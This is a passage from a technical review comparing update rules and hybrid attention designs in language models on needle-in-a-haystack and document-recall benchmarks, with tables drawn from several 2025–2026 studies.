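| KDA | S-NIAH-3 | 63.2 / 26.2 | 57.2 / 31.2 | 68.8 / 24.8 | 67.2 / 19.0 |
| KDA | MK-NIAH-1 | 44.2 / 28.0 | 34.8 / 16.6 | 37.0 / 20.8 | 30.2 / 20.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | S-NIAH-1 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.8 |
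| Gated DeltaNet-2 | S-NIAH-2 | 100.0 / 93.0 | 87.2 / 60.6 | 93.8 / 74.2 | 95.4 / 56.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | S-NIAH-3 | 89.8 / 31.8 | 41.2 / 26.4 | 80.0 / 30.0 | 78.2 / 29.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | MK-NIAH-1 | 51.4 / 37.8 | 31.8 / 29.6 | 32.8 / 23.8 | 25.8 / 23.0 |

The same rule can score very differently under nearly the same recipe. Gated DeltaNet-2 recalled 89.8% of UUIDs at 2,000 tokens in its own paper and 41.2% in the tests by Li and colleagues. KDA's recall of numbers in 4,000 tokens of essays was 89.0% in the first study and 50.2% in the second. Random variation in the choice of prompts accounts for only about four points either way.

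Softmax Transformers' scores also vary between studies. In the first three studies, they scored 51.2%, 99.6% and 98.4% on S-NIAH-1 at 4,000 tokens. Prompt wording, code details and random differences between training runs could all contribute. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's tests, a single colon in the prompt greatly changed KDA's score.

Some runs also look faulty. Li and colleagues' Mamba-2 model recalled no UUIDs at 1,000 or 2,000 tokens but 10.6% at 4,000, which forgetting can't explain. Mamba-3's scores also vary a lot. The Mamba-3 paper reports 88.2% on S-NIAH-1 at 4,000 tokens for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000-token sequences, whereas the two versions that Qian and colleagues trained on sequences of the same length scored 16.6% and 43.2%.

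The NVIDIA researchers emphasize Gated DeltaNet-2's lead on MK-NIAH-1, where the model must pick the right one of four similar needles. In the three other studies, Gated DeltaNet-2 scored below KDA on this task at 2,000 tokens, and it also scored below Gated DeltaNet in the two studies that tested both. At 4,000 tokens, most scores in these rows of the table are close to the 25% expected from guessing. Two of the three other studies did find Gated DeltaNet-2's advantage on UUIDs at 2,000 tokens.

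Gated DeltaNet-2 held its advantage best on repeated filler at twice the training length, where it scored between 92.8% and 99.8% in all four studies (counting the largest models of Qian and colleagues). KDA scored between 70.6% and 96.4%, and Gated DeltaNet between 46.0% and 97.6%.

Averaging the eight scores for each rule gives a clearer view of the ranking. The last row shows each paper's newest design.

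| Rule | *Gated DeltaNet-2* | Li and colleagues | *Integral DeltaNet* | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 57 | 30 | 54 | – |
| Mamba-3 SISO | 52 | 54 | – | 32 |
| Mamba-3 MIMO | 62 | 59 | – | 49 |
| DeltaNet | – | – | 66 | – |
| Gated DeltaNet | 71 | 66 | 66 | – |
| KDA | 69 | 61 | 63 | 61 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 75 | 60 | 67 | 64 |
| New design | 75 (same model) | 65 (GSA2) | 73 (Integral KDA), 72 (Integral GDN-2) | 70 (Dual DeltaNet) |

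Gated DeltaNet-2 scores 4.6 points higher than Gated DeltaNet in its own paper and 0.9 points higher in *Integral DeltaNet*, but 5.9 points lower in the tests by Li and colleagues. Both average 67% over the three studies, and KDA averages 64%. GSA2 has the highest average across all 24 needle settings that Li and colleagues report, 42.1% compared with 39.8% for KDA, but it is level with Gated DeltaNet on the eight settings used here.

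### Head-wise and channel-wise gates

KDA's channel-wise gates can do anything that Gated DeltaNet's head-wise gates can, so KDA should score at least as well if training finds the best settings. Haller and colleagues nevertheless concluded from their distilled models that head-wise gates control memory better. Their KDA student looked badly trained, though, so the comparison needs support from other evidence.

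Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers to read 4,096 random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 and then reproduce them. They switched off all writing, erasing and decay while the layer reproduced the tokens, so its score depends on what it kept during the first reading. The table shows the percentage of tokens each layer got right.

| | No gate | Head-wise gate | Channel-wise gate |
|---|---|---|---|
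| Additive rule | 91.4 (linear attention) | 83.7 (GLA with head-wise gates) | 66.8 (GLA) |
| Delta rule | 90.4 (DeltaNet) | 88.0 (Gated DeltaNet) | 48.5 (KDA) |

Gates can only hurt performance on this task because every token matters, so the best a layer can do is learn to hold its gates at one, where nothing decays. Head-wise gates came fairly close, but in the channel-wise models a substantial share of the channels never learned to retain information and kept erasing what the layer had stored.

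KDA got 1,988 tokens correct. Smaller layers of this kind copy about one token for every 30 numbers in the state, and at that ratio 1,988 tokens need about 60,000 numbers. If the layer has 131,072 numbers, as in Lindqvist and Orvieto's language models, KDA used less than half of them and wasted the rest.

The problem seems to grow with sequence length. In layers with smaller states, which copied about 1,000 tokens at most, all six variants had recall within roughly 6% of plain linear attention's. A channel's gate has to average about 0.9993 to keep half of a fact's strength for 1,000 tokens, and 0.9998 to keep it for 4,096. A channel-wise model must learn this separately for every key dimension. A head-wise gate is shared by all the dimensions of its head, so it probably gets a stronger and steadier training signal.

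On ordinary language, the same researchers found the opposite, with KDA having the best overall recall of their four fixed-state models, both on repeated rare word pairs and on questions about documents. The two results are compatible because forgetting helps with language. A channel that fades quickly can track the current sentence while a slower one retains a name, and a language model may never need the thousands of exact facts that the copying task requires. However, channel-wise gates alone aren't enough. GLA also has them but lacks the delta rule, and it was the weakest of the four on distant word pairs.

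Other studies show a similar split, with KDA ahead of Gated DeltaNet by less than a point each time. On six tasks that require finding details in documents of up to 2,000 tokens, KDA averaged 28.7 and Gated DeltaNet 28.1 in the NVIDIA team's tests. *Integral DeltaNet* reports 35.4 and 34.7 for its larger models and 21.1 and 20.7 for its smaller ones.

Gated DeltaNet has a higher average than KDA on needle tests in all three studies that tested both. In the NVIDIA paper, KDA would be ahead if the average left out UUID recall at 4,000 tokens. Gated DeltaNet's score there is oddly high at 60.6%, more than its own 54.2% at 2,000 tokens and almost twice the next-best recurrent model's score.

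The evidence slightly favors head-wise gates for exact recall and channel-wise gates for documents. The copying gap is far larger than either difference, but training may close it. One simple option to try is initializing KDA's channel gates very near one, since a similar initialization helped Mamba-type layers learn to copy.

### What the gate and the delta rule each add

Adding the delta rule to a gated model helps in all of these comparisons. Gated DeltaNet, KDA and Gated DeltaNet-2 have higher averages than Mamba-2 and both versions of Mamba-3 in every study that tested them, although the smallest gap is less than one point. The Mamba models also differ in other parts of their design, which could also contribute to the gaps. The NVIDIA team avoided this problem by testing a version of Gated DeltaNet-2 without the delta rule, which also did worse.

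Newer results weaken the case for adding a gate to the delta rule. In the original Gated DeltaNet case study, DeltaNet recalled only 18.6% of numbers from 4,000 tokens of essays, against 92.2% with a gate. *Integral DeltaNet* repeats this comparison at the same model size, token count and training length, and reports 80.6% for DeltaNet and 89.8% for Gated DeltaNet. At 8,000 tokens, DeltaNet is ahead, with 47.6% against 28.0% on essays and 100% against 63.6% on repeated filler. DeltaNet's earlier failure on essays was evidently not inherent to its update rule. The newer model may have done better because it learned weaker writes for ordinary text, which would preserve the needle for longer.

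Results on documents are mixed. *Integral DeltaNet* reports that Gated DeltaNet scores 1.9 points higher than DeltaNet at both model sizes. But in the 2.8-billion-parameter models that Peng and colleagues trained, DeltaNet scored higher than Gated DeltaNet on both extraction tasks, with 11.8% against 8.3% on FDA and 46.1% against 44.3% on SWDE, a similar task with web pages.

### How large a lead has to be

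The researchers in these papers tested their own new designs. In all four papers with detailed needle tables, the new design has the best overall needle score among the recurrent models. The researchers know their own design best and may have tuned it more than the others. None of the needle tables shows how much scores vary between training runs.

Gated DeltaNet, KDA and Gated DeltaNet-2 appear in all three studies with matching recipes, which allows a rough estimate of how much a rule's score varies from study to study. After subtracting each study's average across the three rules, the remaining variation for a single rule has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. The difference between two rules then has a standard deviation of about 3.9 points, so a lead in a single study should be around eight points before it counts for much. This estimate is based on only nine averages and could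 easily be off by half.

Gated DeltaNet-2's paper reports a 4.6-point lead over Gated DeltaNet, which falls short of that. Dual DeltaNet's 9-point lead over KDA at one billion parameters and Integral KDA's 10-point lead over KDA are large enough. But Dual DeltaNet led by less than three points in the smaller models, and Integral KDA has a state twice as large as KDA's.

Unequal state sizes may affect other comparisons as well. Peng and colleagues note that Gated DeltaNet doubles the value dimension by default, which doubles its state unless researchers correct for it. Peng's team corrected for it when measuring speed, and the NVIDIA team and Qian and colleagues also matched state sizes in their tests. With matched states and three training runs per rule, a five-point lead would be just large enough to detect.

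## What needle scores say about larger and hybrid models

Most comparisons of update rules use models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and texts of 8,000 tokens or fewer. The largest models with fixed-state layers process up to a million tokens, and they are hybrids that also contain softmax-attention layers. The differences in scale and architecture both change what a needle score measures.

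### Texts grow faster than states

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a hybrid with 550 billion parameters and a width of 8,192. Each of its Mamba layers has a state of about 2.1 million numbers, four times as many as a Mamba-2 layer of width 2,048. But the model accepts texts of a million tokens, about 250 times as long as the usual 4,000-token test.

This makes a full state more plausible in large models than in small ones. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter hybrid with 36 KDA layers of 64 heads each. If each head has a state of 128 × 128 numbers, one layer can hold about 43,000 associations, according to the noise calculation for random keys. A 4,096-token haystack would use at most a tenth of that capacity. A million tokens would need about 24 times that capacity, unless the layer wrote most of them weakly. Unfamiliar context length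 should matter less for this model, because Upstage trained it on 0.9 trillion tokens in a final stage that extended the context to a million tokens.

### Needles at 128,000 tokens

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* reports the most detailed needle results for mid-sized models on long texts. The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models on 8,000-token sequences, then fine-tuned them on 128,000-token sequences from books. Their method, TTT-E2E, continues training as it reads. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes a gradient step on next-token prediction that updates some of the weights in the last quarter of the layers. Those weights serve as its fixed-size state. An earlier method, TTT-KVB, trains small networks inside each layer to map keys to values.

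All the models except the full-attention model use sliding-window attention, in which a softmax layer attends to only the last 8,000 tokens. The 5:1 model has one full-attention layer for every five sliding-window layers. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers on S-NIAH-1, S-NIAH-2 and S-NIAH-3, in that order.

| Model | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100 / 99 / 64 | 100 / 100 / 64 | 100 / 100 / 67 | 100 / 100 / 83 | 99 / 86 / 64 |
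| Window and full, 5:1 | 100 / 100 / 63 | 93 / 100 / 56 | 88 / 99 / 32 | 69 / 89 / 17 | 21 / 29 / 6 |
| Window only | 100 / 100 / 57 | 50 / 43 / 41 | 26 / 28 / 24 | 13 / 16 / 9 | 7 / 5 / 5 |
| Mamba-2 and window | 99 / 99 / 77 | 49 / 43 / 36 | 26 / 28 / 24 | 13 / 16 / 8 | 7 / 5 / 4 |
| Gated DeltaNet and window | 100 / 100 / 91 | 50 / 43 / 45 | 26 / 27 / 23 | 13 / 16 / 7 | 7 / 5 / 3 |
| TTT-KVB and window | 98 / 100 / 74 | 43 / 43 / 34 | 22 / 27 / 23 | 10 / 16 / 6 | 1 / 5 / 4 |
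| TTT-E2E and window | 100 / 99 / 77 | 46 / 43 / 44 | 24 / 28 / 24 | 13 / 16 / 10 | 6 / 5 / 3 |

Full attention does far better than everything else on long texts. The fixed-state models' scores on S-NIAH-1 are close to the percentage of the text that fits in an 8,000-token window, which is 50% for a 16,000-token text, 25% for 32,000 tokens and about 6% for 128,000. The model with a window and no recurrent layers scores nearly the same as the models with Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet. The models apparently find the needles inside the window and hardly any others, so the recurrent layers add almost nothing.

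This could be due to the training recipe rather than a limit on the state. During pretraining, the attention window was as long as the sequences, so softmax attention could reach every earlier token and the recurrent layers never had to recall anything on their own. Facts fell outside the window only during fine-tuning, which used about 5% as many tokens. Much smaller Gated DeltaNet models without softmax attention have learned to recall most numbers from 4,000 tokens of essays, so these results probably understate what a fixed-size state can do.

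A shortage of storage also seems unlikely. The state of the 760-million-parameter TTT-E2E has 88 million numbers, more than four times as many as the state of a similarly sized Mamba-2.

### Predicting well without recalling details

The researchers don't regard the needle scores as a failure of their method, because they think a model can use a long text well by compressing it, and compression leaves out "seemingly irrelevant details, such as the target string". They compare this to a person remembering what a first lecture taught but not the lecturer's first word. Their evidence is that TTT-E2E predicts the next token of a book better than full attention on average, at every context length up to 128,000 tokens.

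The loss results show only that average prediction can stay good with almost no exact recall. Most of TTT-E2E's advantage comes from the early part of the text, and it exists even in the first 1,000 tokens, before the method has updated any weights. At that point the two models do the same computation with different weights, so the advantage can't come from a better memory of distant text. Near the end of the text, the two models predict about equally well.

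Average loss can hide poor performance on the few tokens for which recall matters, as Lindqvist and Orvieto's breakdown of KDA's loss showed. A model could match a full-attention model's average loss and still fail to retrieve an account number from the first page of a document.

### How many softmax layers a hybrid needs

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, trained 72 models with different mixes of linear and full-attention layers. The table shows the average RULER scores for four update rules. The models with useful recall had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens.

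| Linear layers per full-attention layer | DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet | GLA | HGRN2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No full attention | 32.0 | 35.6 | 14.4 | 20.3 |
| 24 | 41.7 | 34.1 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 12 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 | 36.8 |
| 6 | 37.1 | 42.5 | 33.0 | 43.4 |
| 3 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 33.2 | 39.5 |

A Transformer scored 42.3. Using one full-attention layer for every 24 linear ones doubled GLA's score. Full attention also narrowed the gap between the best and worst update rules, from 21 points in purely linear models to 10 points at a linear-to-full ratio of 3:1. Scores on ordinary language benchmarks hardly changed with the ratio, so a developer who used them to choose it would miss most of the effect on recall.

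The trend is noisier than Wang and colleagues suggest. The average across these four rules rises only from 33.8 at 24:1 to 39.7 at 3:1, though they write that this change nearly doubles recall. DeltaNet does almost as well at 24:1 as at 3:1, and worse at the ratios in between.

The linear layers in a hybrid still affect its recall. Wang and colleagues found that RetNet hybrids had almost no recall even with full-attention layers. A softmax layer computes its keys and queries from the vectors that earlier layers produce, so poor linear layers can make a needle hard to find even when it is still in the cache. Linear layers can also help a hybrid learn to retrieve. In *Retrievit* (2026), hybrids needed less data than either Transformers or purely recurrent models to learn to find a repeated sequence of tokens, although Transformers were better at retrieving a token by its position. Changing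 the update rule can therefore raise a hybrid's needle score even if no needle passes through the fixed state.

### Removing the attention layers

If softmax attention layers do the retrieving, switching them off should destroy recall. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) tested this on three hybrids: RecurrentGemma with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Jamba-Mini, which has 51 billion parameters and attention in four of its 32 layers. With attention switched off, all three scored zero on needles in texts of up to 4,096 tokens. Giving the models the document and question twice, which helps purely recurrent models, did not restore any recall.

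Michalak and Abreu conclude that Jamba retrieved almost perfectly with about 15% of its attention heads, but they also describe its accuracy as declining well before the heads were cut to that level, so the threshold is uncertain. Jamba lost about 6 points on the MMLU exam with only those heads and about 42 with no attention. Removing attention thus damages more than needle recall, and some of the failure on needles could come from that wider damage.

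Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, left the layers in place and changed only what they remembered. They used Qwen3.5-4B, which has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer, and Falcon-H1-3B, which runs Mamba and attention side by side:

1. The model read a short context, such as a small dictionary, in the normal way.
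2. The researchers kept either the attention cache or the recurrent state and reset the other.
3. The model then read the question with all its layers working and answered.

The models kept 64% to 98% of their normal accuracy at looking up dictionary values and list items when they had only the cache, but got none right when they had only the recurrent state. They failed even on very short lists, and the state can't have been too small to hold a handful of items.

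The state did carry other information. When the context included an instruction to answer in a particular language, the state alone preserved 70% to 80% of the normal accuracy, while the cache alone preserved about 1%. The state also kept the gist of the text. After reading a list with words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", a model with only the state wrongly reported that "sleep" had been on it.

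Resetting half of a model's memory puts it in a situation that didn't occur in training. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also paired the cache from one context with the recurrent state from another, so that both halves were normal, which makes this a fairer test of which memory the model relies on. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the value from the first context, in the language requested in the second. This doesn't prove that the state held no values, because the model could have used the cache's value even if the state held another.

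These experiments don't measure what a fixed state could do in a model without attention. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) warns that removing a part after training is different from training without it. Purely recurrent models recall needles, though imperfectly. The recurrent layers of hybrids don't, most likely because softmax attention learns recall more easily, so training puts little pressure on the recurrent layers to learn it too.

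Bick and colleagues used this division of labor to shrink the state dimension of the recurrent layers to an eighth of its size, with limited loss, in a hybrid with only ten attention heads. If a needle score holds up after such a cut, we can infer very little about the state from it.

### Kimi Linear and the largest hybrids

Zhang and colleagues ran a controlled comparison at a larger scale, training Kimi Linear on the same 1.4 trillion tokens as a full-attention model and a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers. Kimi Linear has 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any one token, and about a quarter of its layers use full attention. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, Kimi Linear scored 84.3, the full-attention model 81.3 and the Gated DeltaNet hybrid 80.5.

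So a hybrid can match full attention on texts of this length, at least on RULER's mix of tasks. The two hybrids differ in their linear layers, which suggests that KDA adds about four points here. That advantage could come from better storage in the state or from better input to the softmax layers, and the scores don't show which. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) compares its own rule with Gated DeltaNet and KDA in smaller models, with 25 billion parameters, trained at a length of 32,000 tokens. The new rule scored highest on RULER up to 16,000 tokens but about the same as the others from 32,000 to 128,000.

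Later models have kept a similar proportion of full attention. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports a median share of one quarter of layers across seven hybrids from 2026. In Kimi K3, 24 of 93 layers use full attention. They keep a compressed entry for every token, and these entries take up 22.9 GiB per million tokens. Upstage kept softmax attention in 12 of Solar Open 2's 48 layers and says these layers provide the exact recall that linear attention lacks.

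There is little published evidence about recall at a million tokens. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists a context length of 1,048,576 tokens, but IntuitionLabs' *kimi k3 long context evaluation* found no needle, RULER or LongBench score for the model, either from Moonshot or from any independent tester.

The November update makes such a score even harder to interpret. According to Raschka, K3.1 Pro replaces full attention in the 24 layers with a sparse version, in which a learned component selects at most 2,048 earlier tokens for each query. The model could now miss a needle because this component did not select it, even though the needle's entry was still in the cache.

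### Reasoning training can damage recall

A hybrid can also lose its recall after pretraining. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned HypeNet, a family of hybrids converted from Transformers, on worked solutions to mathematics problems. This chain-of-thought fine-tuning trains a model to write out its reasoning. The table gives needle scores for the 9-billion-parameter version.

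| Training | S-NIAH-2, 64K | S-NIAH-2, 128K | S-NIAH-2, 256K | S-NIAH-3, 64K | S-NIAH-3, 128K | S-NIAH-3, 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 95.8 | 72.4 | 67.2 | 95.0 | 83.8 | 52.0 |
| Chain of thought | 64.2 | 17.4 | 9.4 | 90.0 | 47.8 | 22.8 |
| Chain of thought, old queries and keys restored | 100.0 | 44.0 | 19.6 | 97.0 | 66.4 | 42.6 |
| Ordinary instructions instead | 97.8 | 88.2 | 78.4 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 86.8 |

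At 256,000 tokens, recall of numbers from essays fell from 67.2% to 9.4%. On S-NIAH-1, which uses repeated filler, the model scored 100% before and after, so running only that task would have missed the drop. Ordinary instruction tuning raised the scores, which rules out fine-tuning in general as the cause.

Zhou and colleagues think the problem lies in the softmax layers. A step in a worked solution depends mostly on the steps just before it, so training on such text strengthens attention to nearby tokens and makes the model worse at attending to distant ones. To test this, they restored the query and key matrices in these layers to their values from before fine-tuning and left all other weights unchanged.

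At 64,000 tokens this restored recall completely. At 256,000 it recovered only 10 of the 58 points lost on S-NIAH-2, but about two thirds of the loss on S-NIAH-3. The softmax layers were clearly part of the problem, but something else had also changed at the longest lengths. The effect was smaller in the version with 5 billion parameters, where recall on S-NIAH-2 at 256,000 tokens fell only from 93.4% to 83.6%.

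These drops happened in models whose states stayed the same size. A needle score for a base model may therefore be a poor guide to the released version, especially if the developer has trained it heavily on reasoning.

### Needle scores and recall from real documents

Needle tests predict how well models recall details from real documents when the models differ greatly in size and training, but they are much less reliable for choosing between similar models.

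Qian and colleagues trained the single-write (SISO) and multi-write (MIMO) versions of Mamba-3 at three sizes and ran both kinds of test. In the table, the needle score is the average over four RULER tasks. Extraction is the average of SWDE and FDA, which test the retrieval of details from web pages and documents, and question answering is the average of four other datasets.

| Parameters | Version | Needles | Extraction | Question answering |
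|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | SISO | 13.0 | 3.3 | 17.5 |
| 130 million | MIMO | 11.7 | 4.0 | 17.5 |
| 340 million | SISO | 35.0 | 8.8 | 26.4 |
| 340 million | MIMO | 41.5 | 9.3 | 27.5 |
| 1 billion | SISO | 47.3 | 16.6 | 33.1 |
| 1 billion | MIMO | 60.7 | 21.5 | 33.4 |

Needle, extraction and question-answering scores all rise with model size and training. One version of the largest model leads the other by 13 points on needle tests and 5 points on extraction, but the two are almost level on question answering. It makes sense that extraction scores follow needle scores more closely than question-answering scores do, since needle tests and extraction both require an exact string from the text, while a model can answer some questions from general knowledge. But at 340 million parameters, a lead of more than six points on needle tests came with a lead of only half a point on extraction.

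When models use different update rules, the one with the higher needle score can do worse on document tasks. In *Integral DeltaNet*, DeltaNet has a slightly higher needle average than KDA but scores 32.8 on six document tasks, against KDA's 35.4. Training can also raise one kind of score much more than the other. Lindqvist and Orvieto's late recall training nearly doubled KDA's extraction score but barely raised its needle average with the standard prompt.

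Wang and colleagues' hybrids show the sharpest contrast. The table compares the best mix for each update rule with a Transformer on three groups of RULER tasks.

| Model | Single needle | Several similar needles | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet, 3:1 | 87.5 | 29.3 | 30.0 |
| DeltaNet, 3:1 | 79.1 | 34.9 | 39.1 |
| GLA, 3:1 | 78.4 | 31.3 | 34.2 |
| HGRN2, 6:1 | 66.0 | 35.8 | 36.4 |
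| Transformer | 55.9 | 33.2 | 41.2 |

The model with the best single-needle score has the worst question-answering score, and the reverse is true of the Transformer. This pattern may come partly from how Wang and colleagues selected the mixes. They chose those with the highest overall RULER scores, and a model can reach a high average by being strong on one task and weak on another. Even so, a tester who looked only at single-needle scores would have ranked the Transformer last, despite its having the best question-answering score.

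Models without softmax attention also pass easy needle tests and fail harder ones. At 4,000 tokens, the Gated DeltaNet that Li and colleagues trained found 94.6% of the numbers hidden in repeated filler. At that length, it answered 15.2% of RULER's SQuAD questions, where the relevant passage sits among unrelated ones, and 12.6% of questions that require combining two passages. It scored 14.2% on variable tracking, where the model must follow a chain of assignments such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1.

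Memory is only one possible reason for these low scores. The model was also small and had no instruction tuning. Its variable-tracking score was even lower at 1,000 tokens (4.5%), which forgetting can't explain. Longer texts did make SQuAD harder, with the score falling steadily from 26.6% at 1,000 tokens to 12.6% at 8,000.

The DeltaNet in *Integral DeltaNet* recalled every number hidden in 8,000 tokens of filler, but it scored between 2.2 and 13.6 on the six long-document question-answering tasks in LongBench. Those tasks allowed up to 16,000 tokens of text, four times the model's training length, so the unfamiliar length may have contributed to the low scores. But 8,000 tokens was already twice the training length, and the perfect score there did not predict how badly the model would do on real documents.
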